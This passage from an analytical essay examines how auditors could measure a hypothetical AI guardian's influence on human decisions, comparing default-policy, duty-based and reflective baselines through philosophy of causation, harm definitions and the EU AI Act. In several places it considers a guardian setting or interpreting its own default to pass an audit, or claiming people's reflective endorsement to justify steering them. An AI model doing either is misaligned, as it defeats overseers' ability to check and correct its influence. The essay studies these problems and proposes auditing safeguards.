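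Shah proposed instead comparing what someone does with what other people expected them to do. We expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who really did fall unconscious would have a large one. Theft has an impact under both baselines, because nobody expects a passer-by to steal their wallet. Krakovna replied that expectations are also counterfactual and hard to find out. If someone is surprised by a friend's behaviour but feels she should have expected it, it isn't clear what she expected. Shah accepted that he had no clear way to turn his idea into code. He meant it as an account of what people find impactful, not as a way to prevent catastrophes.

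The default-policy baseline fits how people ordinarily talk about influence. Few people would say that a fire brigade had influenced their decisions by putting out fires as usual. But the baseline can't measure existence effects, which are responses to what people expect the guardian to do. The director proceeds because she expects a rescue. If the baseline is a guardian that behaves as she expects, she proceeds there too, so the measured influence is zero whatever the guardian would actually do. The comparison detects influence only when the guardian surprises people before they decide.

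Under this baseline, a guardian's score would also fall as people got used to it. In the guardian's first year, its offer to inspect bridges might surprise a city council and change the council's plans, and that change would count as influence. Twenty years later, every council would expect the offer, so none of the guardian's effect on how cities are run would count, even though that effect would be far larger. If the guardian then stopped inspecting bridges, its measured influence would be enormous.

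### What the default exempts

Despite these problems, a guardian probably needs some default other than inaction. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI is driving a car along a motorway, doing nothing will probably cause a crash. Similarly, if a guardian is holding back an army, letting go would be one of the most influential things it could do. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe baseline policy, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner proposed training a simpler policy to represent what should happen normally, and measuring the AI against that.

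Krakovna had insisted in the same discussion that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. That distinction is hard to maintain for a guardian, because its designers choose its default behavior based on what they think it should do.

An advantage of building the guardian's duties into the default is that stopping a bioweapon doesn't count as breaking the non-interference clause. If the default is to rescue laboratories and block forbidden projects, the guardian can do both without penalty. This largely meets the requirement that a baseline shouldn't count everything.

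Unfortunately, it also exempts the existence effects. If the default includes rescuing, the guardian's measured influence on the director is zero, because she proceeds under the default as well. We can't permit the rescues and still count her boldness, since she is bold because of the rescues. The same holds for anything else in the default. If the default includes engineering advice, the guardian counts as having no influence on the closure of the city's department. If it includes recommending a candidate before each election, the recommendations don't count either, however many votes they change.

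Small changes to the default can change the score a lot, even when the AI and the people it influences behave the same. In the deterrence case, the team tries its project unless it expects a block with probability above 0.8. Suppose the guardian always blocks and everyone knows it, so the team stays away. If the default is to block 75% of the time, the guardian's influence is 1, because the team would try under that default. If the default is to block 85% of the time, its influence is 0, because the team would stay away under that default too.

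Whoever sets the default therefore largely decides whether the guardian has obeyed the clause. Builders who want their system to pass have a reason to write a generous default. A guardian that drafted or interpreted its own default would be judging its own compliance. A legislature seems a better choice, but after some years its members would have grown up with the guardian and would probably regard its existing behaviour as normal.

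Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes an answer for the much smaller problem of insuring individual actions by AI agents in business. Before an agent acts, it pays a toll equal to the difference in risk between its action and a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for making a trade is simulating it. A contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the agent's operator can't pick whichever one makes the toll smallest. Chen stresses that the toll has no single correct value and is well defined only after the parties agree on the default and several other things, such as how to measure risk.

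Fixing the default in a contract stops the operator from changing it later, but the operator can still choose a convenient one at the start. An operator who knows its own business could probably predict which defaults would keep the toll low. The toll also applies only to actions with outside effects, so an agent that deterred people without doing anything would incur no toll.

A fixed default is still much better than one that is updated to match the guardian's behaviour. Suppose people accept a certain kind of proposal with probability 0.5, and the guardian raises this by 0.04 a year for ten years, to 0.9. The clause allows an influence of up to 0.05. If auditors reset the baseline every January to the guardian's behaviour in the previous year, they measure 0.04 each time, and the guardian never exceeds the limit. With the original baseline, they measure 0.08 in the second year, which is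 over the limit.

Kanwal and Tran propose limits of this kind. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a reference policy, and cap both the gap at any one time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. In the example above, the gaps over ten years add up to 2.2, while the yearly changes add up to only 0.4. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but with a fixed reference policy it limits the distance, since a person could move the whole permitted distance in a single step.

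Chen has a related result for insurance. If the toll depends only on the total exposure within an agreed boundary, such as one company's trades over a set period, then splitting a large action into many small ones doesn't reduce the toll. This protection applies only within the boundary, so an operator could still spread its actions across several companies unless the contract links them. Similarly, an auditor would have to add up a guardian's influence across years and subjects instead of checking each piece of advice separately.

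Kanwal and Tran leave open what the reference policy should be, suggesting that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the reference is a good human tutor, an AI that shaped a child's values as strongly as the tutor would, and in the same direction, would be measured as having no influence. Kanwal and Tran also warn against favoring non-intervention where people's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as with addiction.

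A default's effects can also change while its wording stays the same. Suppose the default permits the guardian to answer questions about bridges, but few cities would ask because they all have engineers. As cities close their engineering departments, the same permission applies to more and more decisions. A default that is never revised will also keep any mistakes it started with. If it can be revised, each revision can exclude influence that the measure used to count.

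An auditor could at least make the exemption visible by reporting two figures, one measured against the default and one against inaction announced in advance. For the director, these would be 0 and 1. The 1 would mean that the guardian changed her decision, and the 0 that the people who wrote the default had chosen in advance not to count that change. They would then have to defend their choice, perhaps by citing a law or duty that requires the guardian to rescue her.

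## When not intervening counts as influence

A duty can require the guardian to speak or act, so a baseline built on duties has to cover its silences as well. But once silence can count as influence, it is hard to stop short of this argument:

1. The guardian influences a decision if the decision depends on what the guardian did or failed to do.
2. A sufficiently capable guardian could have changed every decision.
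3. Therefore the guardian influences every decision.

If the argument works, no guardian could comply with the non-interference clause, because it would break the clause whether it advised a town council about a new stadium or kept quiet.

### Testing the premises

The second premise is slightly too strong. A guardian can't change a decision it only hears about afterwards, and it might be able to change any one of a million decisions but not all of them. Still, the argument applies to each decision separately, so replacing "every" with "nearly every" would weaken it only slightly.

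The meaning of "could" is less clear. Suppose the builders have fixed the guardian's policy so firmly that it would never comment on a stadium. It has the power to sway the council, but there is no realistic chance that it will. The philosopher Beebee (2004) considers a rule on which a failure to act is a cause only if acting was a reasonably close possibility. She rejects it, partly because the failures of people who are negligent enough would not count as causes. If a man ignores his dog's infection and the dog goes blind, most of us think he caused the blindness, even if he would never have taken the dog to the vet. The rule would similarly exclude the silence of a guardian built never to warn anybody. Beebee also sees no principled way to decide how close the possibility must be.

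The second premise is also true of ordinary people, more than one might expect. Anyone with a phone could have rung the mayor on the morning of the vote with an argument she hadn't considered. If not ringing her counts as influence, then millions of people influenced the stadium vote.

The first premise is the weaker one. Suppose the council approves the stadium with probability 0.6 if the guardian keeps quiet, 0.9 if it argues in favour and 0.2 if it argues against. Silence then lowers the probability by 0.3 compared with arguing in favour, and raises it by 0.4 compared with arguing against. By the first premise, the guardian pushed the council in both directions by saying nothing. Some philosophers avoid this result by holding that every causal claim has the form "c, rather than c′, caused e, rather than e′" (*The Metaphysics of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022). The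 first premise leaves out c′, the baseline.

The clause is about the difference between the guardian's actual conduct and a baseline. The premise sounds right because "influence" also has a broader sense, which the encyclopedia illustrates with "How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows." This is a relation between two quantities, and it holds even in a week when nobody waters the plant. In this sense a capable guardian does influence nearly every decision, because what it says and what people decide are connected, and it could end that connection only by becoming less capable.

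### The gardener and the Queen

Philosophers have argued for decades about which failures to act are causes. In *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein describes a gardener who fails to water your plant, which dies. If he had watered it, it would have lived, so his failure seems to have caused its death. But the plant would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. Both failures therefore count as causes under a test based only on whether the outcome would have been different. Bernstein calls this the problem of profligate omissions.

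A guardian, like the Queen, fails to do an enormous number of things. But it knows about many of them and could easily help, like the gardener, which is why the argument seems more persuasive about a guardian than about the Queen.

Beebee answers that neither the gardener nor the Queen caused the plant's death. She takes causation to be a relation between events, and a failure to water a plant is not an event, though it can explain one. "The plant died because the gardener didn't water it" is true because the plant would have lived if he had. On her view, it is just as true that the plant died because the Queen didn't water it, but hardly anyone asking about the plant would want that explanation.

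If Beebee is right, a guardian's silence never causes a decision, and the argument fails. But a clause written in terms of explanation would bring the problem back, since "the council approved the stadium because the guardian didn't object" could still be true.

Her view is also compatible with the existence effects. The director in the rescue case is bold because she believes the guardian would save her. That belief came from events, such as the announcement of the guardian's policy or its earlier rescues, and events can be causes. The same applies to a council that treats silence as a sign of safety, because some event must have led it to expect a warning.

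A clause that covered only acts would be easy to exploit. Bernstein compares a lever that detonates a weapon when pressed with one that detonates it when somebody fails to press it. She finds no moral or explanatory difference between killing people with one and with the other. If a government's mail system delivered reports to a minister only after the guardian approved them, the guardian could withhold any report from her by doing nothing.

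Critics have also attacked Beebee's view that people get causation wrong because they mistake good explanations for causes. McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, replies that Beebee's account of explanation treats the gardener and a stranger alike, so it can't explain why people blame only the gardener. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* examines and rejects several reasons for denying that absences are causes, including appeals to physics and to a simpler list of what exists.

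### What the guardian is supposed to do

McGrath's solution is that causation by omission depends on what is normal, meaning what is supposed to happen. In her example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant and doesn't. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, doesn't water it either. Roughly, a failure to act causes an outcome if the act would have prevented the outcome and was the normal way for that to happen. Only Barry's failure passes this test. The standard need not be moral, since an alarm clock is also supposed to ring.

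Suppose a guardian whose job includes warning of catastrophes says nothing about a proposed chemical plant, and the council approves it. The guardian's silence caused the approval if the plant was going to explode, but not if it was only going to bankrupt the town, because the guardian's job didn't include warning about money.

However, habits can also set standards. McGrath describes a man who hikes into a forest every week to water a plant he likes. He has no duty to do so, but when he forgets and the plant dies, his failure is a cause. Similarly, if a guardian had volunteered financial advice every year for a decade and then skipped a year, its silence would count as influence, even though it never owed anyone the advice.

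On McGrath's account, violating one standard is enough for an omission to count as a cause, even if another standard requires the omission. Suppose the clause had always forbidden the financial advice, but the guardian gave it for ten years and began to obey in the eleventh. The guardian should have spoken by the standard of its habits, so its silence still counts as a cause of the council's mistake, even though the clause required it. A charter could prevent this by listing the standards that count and leaving habit out.

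Beebee objects that facts about causes can't depend on anything as vague as norms. If a neighbour often does people favours but always stops after a month, it is unclear whether it's abnormal for her to stop watering their orchids on day 31. This is a serious objection to a theory of causation, but it matters less for a clause, since laws often depend on norms. An auditor would still need a way to decide cases like the neighbour's.

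Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, show how to separate the norms from the rest. In the chemical plant case, let K be 1 if the council wants the plant, G be 1 if the guardian objects, and A be 1 if the council approves. Assume that the council always heeds an objection. Then

A = K × (1 − G)

The actual values are K = 1, G = 0 and A = 1. To show that the guardian's silence caused the approval, we need an alternative in which the guardian objects and the council refuses. The equation gives us one, since it implies that the council would have refused if the guardian had objected. Halpern and Hitchcock also require this alternative to be at least as normal as what actually happened. Whether the guardian had a duty to object or no standing to object doesn't affect the equation. It affects only how the alternatives are ranked by normality, and different rankings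 reproduce the main positions in the debate.

| Position | How normal it is for the guardian to object | Silence about an explosion | Silence about a bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Always less normal than silence | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Omissions are full causes | As normal as the council not wanting the plant | Cause | Cause |
| Omissions are second-class causes | At least as normal as silence, but less normal than the council not wanting the plant | Weaker cause | Weaker cause |
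| It depends on the norms | More normal than silence only where it has a duty to object | Cause | Not a cause |

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the equation describes an objective structure that people could in principle test by intervening. The ranking is open to argument, which they think is appropriate for judgements about who or what caused a particular outcome. They cite a suggestion by Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe that people single out causes to find what to correct. That purpose suits an auditor, who wants to know whether to change the guardian's behaviour.

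The auditor shouldn't necessarily ask the public how much the guardian influenced a decision, because people's judgments about causes can depend on what each party was allowed to do. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment in which people read about a department where administrative assistants may take pens from the receptionist's desk and professors may not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and the receptionist then has no pen when she needs it. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant. A later team repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, but kept the assistant's actions the same, the assistant's average rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53.

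*Absence and Abnormality* cites eight experimental papers from 2009 to 2021 that found that norms affect which events or absences people consider causes. If a mayor had hidden the chemical company's accounts, people would probably attribute less of the bad decision to the guardian, even if a warning from the guardian would have made just as much difference.

### What people are owed

Halpern and Hitchcock also discuss a neighbour who has agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Nobody expects her to water them, though she is still obliged to. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she is no less to blame, but that people may attribute less of the damage to her and more to the owner who chose her.

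In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick found the same split between what is expected and what is owed when he tried to distinguish threats from offers. Roughly, a threat would leave someone worse off than the normal and expected course of events, and an offer would leave him better off. But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In Nozick's example, an owner beats his slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave can predict, but a threat compared with what he is owed, which is never to be beaten.

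Nozick solved this by using whichever course the person would prefer, so the owner's proposal is a threat. By the same rule, a drug dealer threatens an addict when he says he will stop selling to him unless the addict beats somebody up. Nobody owes the addict drugs, but he would prefer the usual supply.

The two baselines can also give different results for a guardian that does nothing. Suppose its charter requires it to warn a town of floods, but it never has. The town builds a flood barrier with probability 0.9 when it gets no warnings, and would build one with probability 0.3 if it could rely on them. The guardian's silence has no influence when measured against what the town has learned to expect, but an influence of 0.6 when measured against what the town is owed.

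Nozick's rule is hard to apply to a policy that affects many people. In the deterrence case, the team would prefer a world without blocking, but its neighbours may prefer the protection. In a 1987 book on coercion, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer used moral entitlements instead to distinguish threats from offers. Someone who demands $10,000 to save a drowning stranger is making a threat if he has a duty to save the stranger anyway, and an offer if he doesn't.

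By this standard, the guardian's influence on the director in the rescue case is 0 if it owes her a rescue and 1 if it doesn't. In the deterrence case, its influence on a team planning a bioweapon is 0, because that team has no right to go ahead unblocked. Another team might give up a harmless project because it wrongly expects a block. If the guardian owes people clear notice of what it will block, this second team would have tried its project under the baseline, so the influence is 1. Comparing with announced inaction gives 1 for both teams, so it can't distinguish justified deterrence from a misunderstanding.

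A charter that relied on duties would have to keep them from multiplying as the guardian's abilities grew. Halpern and Hitchcock note that we might count a neighbour's failure to water flowers as a cause, even if she had made no promise, if she saw them wilting, knew how much they mattered to their owner and could easily have watered them. A guardian would be in that position nearly all the time. If knowing about a problem and being able to fix it easily creates a duty to help, the guardian has a duty to help with almost every decision, and the argument that it influences everything applies again.

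### Defaults in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm for AI systems also have to choose a baseline. The most widely accepted philosophical account uses what would have happened if nobody had performed the action. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead. For a drug, this might be a placebo. For a negligent doctor, it might be standard clinical practice. The expected harm is then the average of

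max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U is how well things go for the person. If she does better than she would have under the default, the harm is zero, and the gain counts separately as a benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, a gain of 0.3 over no treatment. The first has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. The second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because it kills a fifth of the half who would have lived anyway.

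These figures use no treatment as the default. If the default were the first treatment, a doctor who did nothing would be causing harm. Whether a silent guardian causes harm also depends on the default. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a chemical plant will explode, causing the town a loss of 100, and the council would heed a warning. Saying nothing does no harm, whatever happens, if the default is silence, but it has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5 if the default is to warn of every explosion.

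In 2022 the computer scientists Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a rival definition of harm that uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In the simplest version, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action is harmful if it leaves someone below that level and the agent could have done something better for her. They object that this definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful. The definition also has the odd implication that a very capable guardian would be harming almost everyone below the chosen level, including people it had never dealt with, because it could nearly always have done something better for them.

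Agreeing on a default wouldn't reveal whether the guardian was trying to respect it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that observers can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how much harm it believes its decisions cause. An auditor could measure the harm from a guardian's silence without learning whether the guardian had foreseen it.

### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses the word "otherwise" without defining it. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take one "that they would not have otherwise taken", and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It took effect in February 2025, and since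 August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The wording suggests a comparison with the same person deciding without the technique, with her judgement intact, rather than with a world without the AI. The European Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines draw on EU consumer law, which has used almost the same phrase since 2005. The test there is what an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, would have decided without the unfair practice, so nobody has to reconstruct what a particular customer would have done.

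Nothing in the rescue, deterrence or adviser cases would count as wrong under this test. The director, the team and the city understand their situation and respond sensibly to it, so the guardian hasn't impaired anybody's judgement. The Act was written for products that trick people, and it doesn't cover influence that works through accurate beliefs.

A trader can break consumer law by leaving out information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. A court must decide which information the trader should have given before it can find that withholding it misled anyone, so the rule depends on a baseline of what people are owed. Article 5(1)(a) has no separate rule about omissions, although keeping quiet could presumably be part of a deceptive technique.

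### Is the definition circular?

A baseline of duties may seem circular. If influence means departing from what the guardian owes people, and what it owes them is not to influence them, we have defined neither influence nor duty.

In the rescue case, for example, the clause permits the rescue if we assume that the guardian owes it to the director, and forbids it if we assume that the guardian doesn't. Both answers are consistent, and the definition gives us no reason to prefer either.

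Halpern and Hitchcock point out a similar limit to their own method. In the pen experiment, they can tell from the department's policy that the professor broke a rule without first deciding who caused the problem. If the rule had been "don't cause problems", they would have needed to know who caused the problem before they could tell who had broken it.

The charter can avoid the circle by listing the guardian's duties without mentioning influence. The list might require it to stop accidents that would kill more than a thousand people, to warn of floods and to publish what it will block. An auditor could then measure influence against a guardian that fulfils these duties. The drafters could still write a generous list, as they could with a default policy, but that is a political problem.

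Some duties are hard to write this way. "Don't favour a candidate" is itself a rule about influence, and a guardian that obeyed a ban on false statements could still favour a candidate by choosing which true ones to make. An alternative is a rule about conduct, such as giving every candidate the same answer to the same question. This would be easier to check, but a guardian might satisfy it with answers that helped one candidate more than another.

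A charter might also treat failures to act separately from influence. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, responds to the legal theorist Andrew Simester, who holds that an omission can cause an outcome. Stark wants a fuller explanation of why the law should treat omissions as causes rather than as a separate ground of responsibility for results. Under the second approach, a guardian that failed to warn a council would have broken its duty to warn, and the non-interference clause would cover only its acts and the effects of its known policy. The auditor could then establish the breach without working out what the council would have done if warned.

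## Comparing with what the person would decide on reflection

The reflective baseline starts from what people want, whereas a charter can list what the guardian owes them without asking. The baseline is the decision a person would make after suitable information and deliberation, and an AI's influence is objectionable to the extent that it moves her actual decision away from that one. The auditor asks whether the person would endorse the difference the AI made, rather than whether it made one, as with the other baselines. A doctor who talks a frightened patient into an operation has changed the patient's decision, but hardly anyone would object if the patient would have chosen the operation once he understood it.

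The general formula for influence doesn't capture this by itself. Suppose a town left alone builds a flood barrier with probability 0.3, but would build one with probability 0.9 if its council understood the river. The guardian's advice raises the probability to 0.6. With the reflective decision as the baseline, the guardian's influence is 0.3, although it moved the town in the right direction. A guardian that said nothing would score 0.6 for a mistake the council made unaided. To say that an AI moved a decision away from something, we need to know where the decision started:

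objectionable influence = d(actual, reflective) − d(without the AI, reflective)

The advice now scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and silence scores 0. Only a positive score counts against the guardian. But the formula still contains "without the AI", so an auditor who uses the reflective baseline also has to choose which world without the AI to use.

### Advisers who know more

Philosophers first used imaginary well-informed judges to explain what makes things right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the facts, imagines them vividly and has no personal stake. The observer is the same for everyone, so we can't use it to find out what a particular laboratory director would choose.

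In later theories, each person's adviser is herself with better information. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces the steps that led to these theories. The simplest theory is that something is good for me if I desire it, but this fails when I want a drug without knowing its effects. A second theory is that something is good for me if I would desire it when fully informed. This fails for an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to work on a hard theorem, because working on the theorem would not benefit the actual labourer.

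In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton asked what a person's informed self would want the actual self to want, instead of what it would want for itself. The informed self has full and vivid information about the actual self's situation and makes no errors of reasoning. In 1994 Michael Smith used a similar adviser to explain what people have reason to do, and argued that fully rational advisers would all agree about the same circumstances. The difference between what the informed self would do and what it would advise matters to an auditor. For example, a director who knew everything about her experiment might run it safely by hand, but she would advise her actual self not to try if her actual self lacked that skill.

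Shemmer objects that the adviser needs some standard for giving advice. Suppose the informed self goes through a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now wants the actual self to convert too, though the actual self has no good reason to. Shemmer therefore requires that the advice be justifiable to the actual self, at least in principle. If the actual self couldn't follow the justification, someone they have good reason to trust should be able to. This would be a useful rule for a guardian that claimed to know what a council would decide on reflection, since independent engineers could check its reasons. Shemmer concludes that even the best reading of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being. That is less of a problem for the non-interference clause, which concerns decisions rather than well-being.

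Thaler and Sunstein brought a similar standard into public policy with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They wanted officials and employers to present choices in ways that make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) say in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that the book comes closest to defining this standard when it describes bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

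Thaler and Sunstein's main example is a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever food is displayed most prominently. The manager has to put something at the front, so any order she picks affects what people eat. They conclude that she should choose the order that makes her customers best off. A guardian would face the same problem whenever it listed a council's options.

### Extrapolating what people want

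Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied this kind of standard to a superintelligence. In its introductory example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

In most cases, working out what a person would decide on reflection takes more than supplying one missing fact. Yudkowsky imagines Fred planning to murder Steve and claiming that Steve is a danger to others, when in fact Fred just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he grew into the person he hopes to become. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

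"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes three ways an extrapolation of what a person would want can be hard to use. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. An auditor can handle spread easily, because the reflective baseline can be a probability. Muddle is harder to handle, since there may be no stable decision to compare with.

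Yudkowsky proposed that an AI work out what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and act where their wishes agreed. He suggested that distant extrapolations should count more as warnings than as instructions. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, that might justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. The AI shouldn't guess where the extrapolation became too chaotic. He later decided that some of these rules about influence might not belong in the AI's starting design, but they suit a guardian whose main job is prevention.

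Carroll and colleagues consider a related objective, the "privileged reward", which scores an AI's actions by a single set of preferences treated as the correct one. Yudkowsky's procedure is one way to look for such a set.

### A collection of possible lives

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* tries to define which decisions are a person's own when something far more intelligent surrounds her. It begins with a computer program, whose code determines what it does with every possible input. A computer that doesn't follow the code is running a different program. The computer carries out every step, but the program still determines the result.

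The same person can turn out very differently depending on what happens to her, so the essay considers all her hypothetical histories, which are detailed life stories that together cover every influence she could meet. The collection as a whole doesn't depend on which events actually occur, because it already includes what she would do in all of them.

The next step is to discard the stories in which somebody else has effectively taken over. If an AI rewrites her brain, the decisions that follow aren't hers. The remaining stories might include some without superintelligence or extremely skilled swindlers, and others in which harmless tools slightly improve her thinking. Her decisions in these stories together set the standard for her legitimate decisions.

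Someone has to decide which stories are legitimate, which options they offer and how to combine their results. The essay leaves these decisions mostly to the person as she appears in the stories. This is circular, because her judgements help decide which stories count but also depend on which ones do. The answer should therefore be a fixed point, meaning one that the procedure returns unchanged when given it as input.

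This comparison has an advantage over asking people what they want, because a superintelligence could influence their answers. It can't change what a person would decide in a hypothetical where it doesn't exist. For the same reason, it can't make that decision for them. It may be able to work out what they would decide, but only by following how they would reach the decision.

A younger director might never have been born in a world where nobody built the guardian. Hypothetical histories also avoid this problem, because they begin with her and needn't explain how she came to exist. However, the auditor has to decide at what age they begin. If they begin today, she keeps everything she learned under the guardian, but if they begin at birth, they may produce someone with other values and another profession, who never has to decide about the experiment.

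One commenter thought the essay had missed the more likely danger, that people might defer to the AI instead of developing and keeping skills, possibly including control over their urges. The author replied that the essay was meant to answer a different claim, that people would naturally become unnecessary for arranging their own influence. The collection shows that people's decisions can still be defined, and the author thinks those decisions would be enough to help people grow more capable.

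I think the commenter's objection still holds despite this reply. In the adviser case, the question of what the city would decide if it had kept its engineers could have a good answer, even though the actual council has no engineers and approves a bad bridge. The collection could help an auditor measure that loss if the stories began before the department closed. But it wouldn't restore the council's ability to judge bridge designs. The city would have to act on the answer, or let the guardian act on it.

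Commenters on an earlier essay by the same author, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, also objected that an AI able to predict someone's response to every situation could arrange the situation that produces the response it wants. The author answered that under manipulation this strong, the original person is no longer there to decide. One commenter asked how this applies to someone who repeats everything a cult leader tells him but could choose to stop. A guardian's influence would usually be much milder than the cult leader's. A council that changes its mind after a persuasive report is still the same council, but the auditor needs to know whether the report moved it too far.

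### When reflection has more than one answer

People can reach different conclusions from the same information if they receive it in a different order. A council may approve a flood barrier if it hears from flooded families before it sees the budget, but reject it if it sees the budget first.

The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a deeper form of this problem in the 1990s. To compare two lives properly, an informed adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. But in Shemmer's summary of their objection, seeing things from one point of view can prevent someone from seeing them from another. Someone who has lived as a celebrity may no longer be able to experience a quiet village life as a villager would. Sobel also considered an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of Sobel's argument, notes that this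 adviser might give conflicting judgements at different times. Somebody would then have to decide how to combine them.

Rosati added that a person might not recognise the informed adviser as herself. According to Norlin's 1995 review of her paper, Rosati starts from the idea that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. A director could accept that a vastly better-informed version of herself would decline the experiment and still not see why that should matter to her.

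In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives the extreme example of a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around. This "galaxy Joe" can't explain the appeal, but says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether his advanced self has understood something precious or gone wrong.

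One of Carlsmith's more ordinary examples is a novel with no factual or logical errors that turns most of its readers from altruists into egoists. Whether a person's reflection ends in egoism may then depend on whether it includes the novel. We could ask her whether to include it, but she may be undecided. We could instead ask her reflective self, but if the novel had converted her, she would probably be glad to have read it. Carlsmith concludes that it is too easy for a process of reflection to produce someone who approves of that process.

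Different orders of reflection might lead to the same place, though nobody has shown that they do. We could also accept some vagueness. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to spend everything on eating bricks, even if those versions disagree about much else. A commenter on his essay suggests taking small steps, with each slightly wiser version of the person choosing how to take the next. This seems best suited to removing obvious mistakes, and the commenter agrees that hard questions about which path is best would soon return.

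An auditor could apply the second reply by using a range. Suppose every reasonable order of reflection gives a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 that the council would build the barrier. If the guardian's involvement leaves the actual probability at 0.2, it is at least 0.4 below any probability the council would endorse. If the actual probability is 0.7, it falls within the range and the auditor has no objection. But the guardian could move the council from 0.6 to 0.9 and the auditor would not count any of that change.

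### Whether there is anything to recover

Infante and colleagues doubt that people have a hidden set of consistent preferences that reflection would reveal. They describe an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 for students who already had the mug and were asked about selling it, and $3.12 for students choosing between the mug and money. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake.

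Infante and colleagues then return to the cafeteria and imagine a SuperReasoner with Einstein's intelligence, a huge memory and Gandhi's self-control. In every other way he is like Joe, an ordinary customer who picks whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. If nothing determines how to weigh one against the other, he has no overall preference. He still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent food, and they can't find any rule of sound reasoning that he breaks by following it.

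Even if rationality required Joe to rank the two, he would have to make up a ranking. It wouldn't follow that he had held it all along. Infante and colleagues use the term "inner rational agent" for the imaginary person who does hold such a ranking, supposedly trapped inside a shell of human psychology. They argue that economists have given no psychological account of how this agent reasons.

This matters for a guardian that frames people's choices. An AI that gave students mugs before asking them to price the mugs could more than double the prices they named. If there is no correct price, the AI hasn't moved the students away from one, and the reflective baseline can't show whether its influence was objectionable.

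The argument doesn't apply equally to every decision. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for the same electricity, because we can assume everyone prefers the lower bill. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner rational agent, relying instead on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But consistency alone would only require the students to settle on one price for the mug, which could be either $3.12 or $7.12.

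Comparing a person's decision with what they would decide on reflection is most useful when they have a fact wrong. If a director believes that a broken guardian works, we can say what she would do if she knew the truth. The comparison is least useful when a person is choosing between two ways of life that they value for different reasons, and the AI's influence may be hardest to notice in those choices.

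### Who works out the answer

Nobody can ask a better-informed version of a council what it would decide, so someone has to predict the answer, and the guardian would probably make the best predictions. A guardian that favored a barrier could report that the council would want one on reflection, and the actual council could not refute it.

Yudkowsky is wary of this among humans. He thinks a friend should drop the matter if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, and he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He doesn't apply the same rule to superintelligences. He thinks a powerful AI wouldn't be helping Fred if it granted him a disastrous wish because Fred had ordered it to stop warning him.

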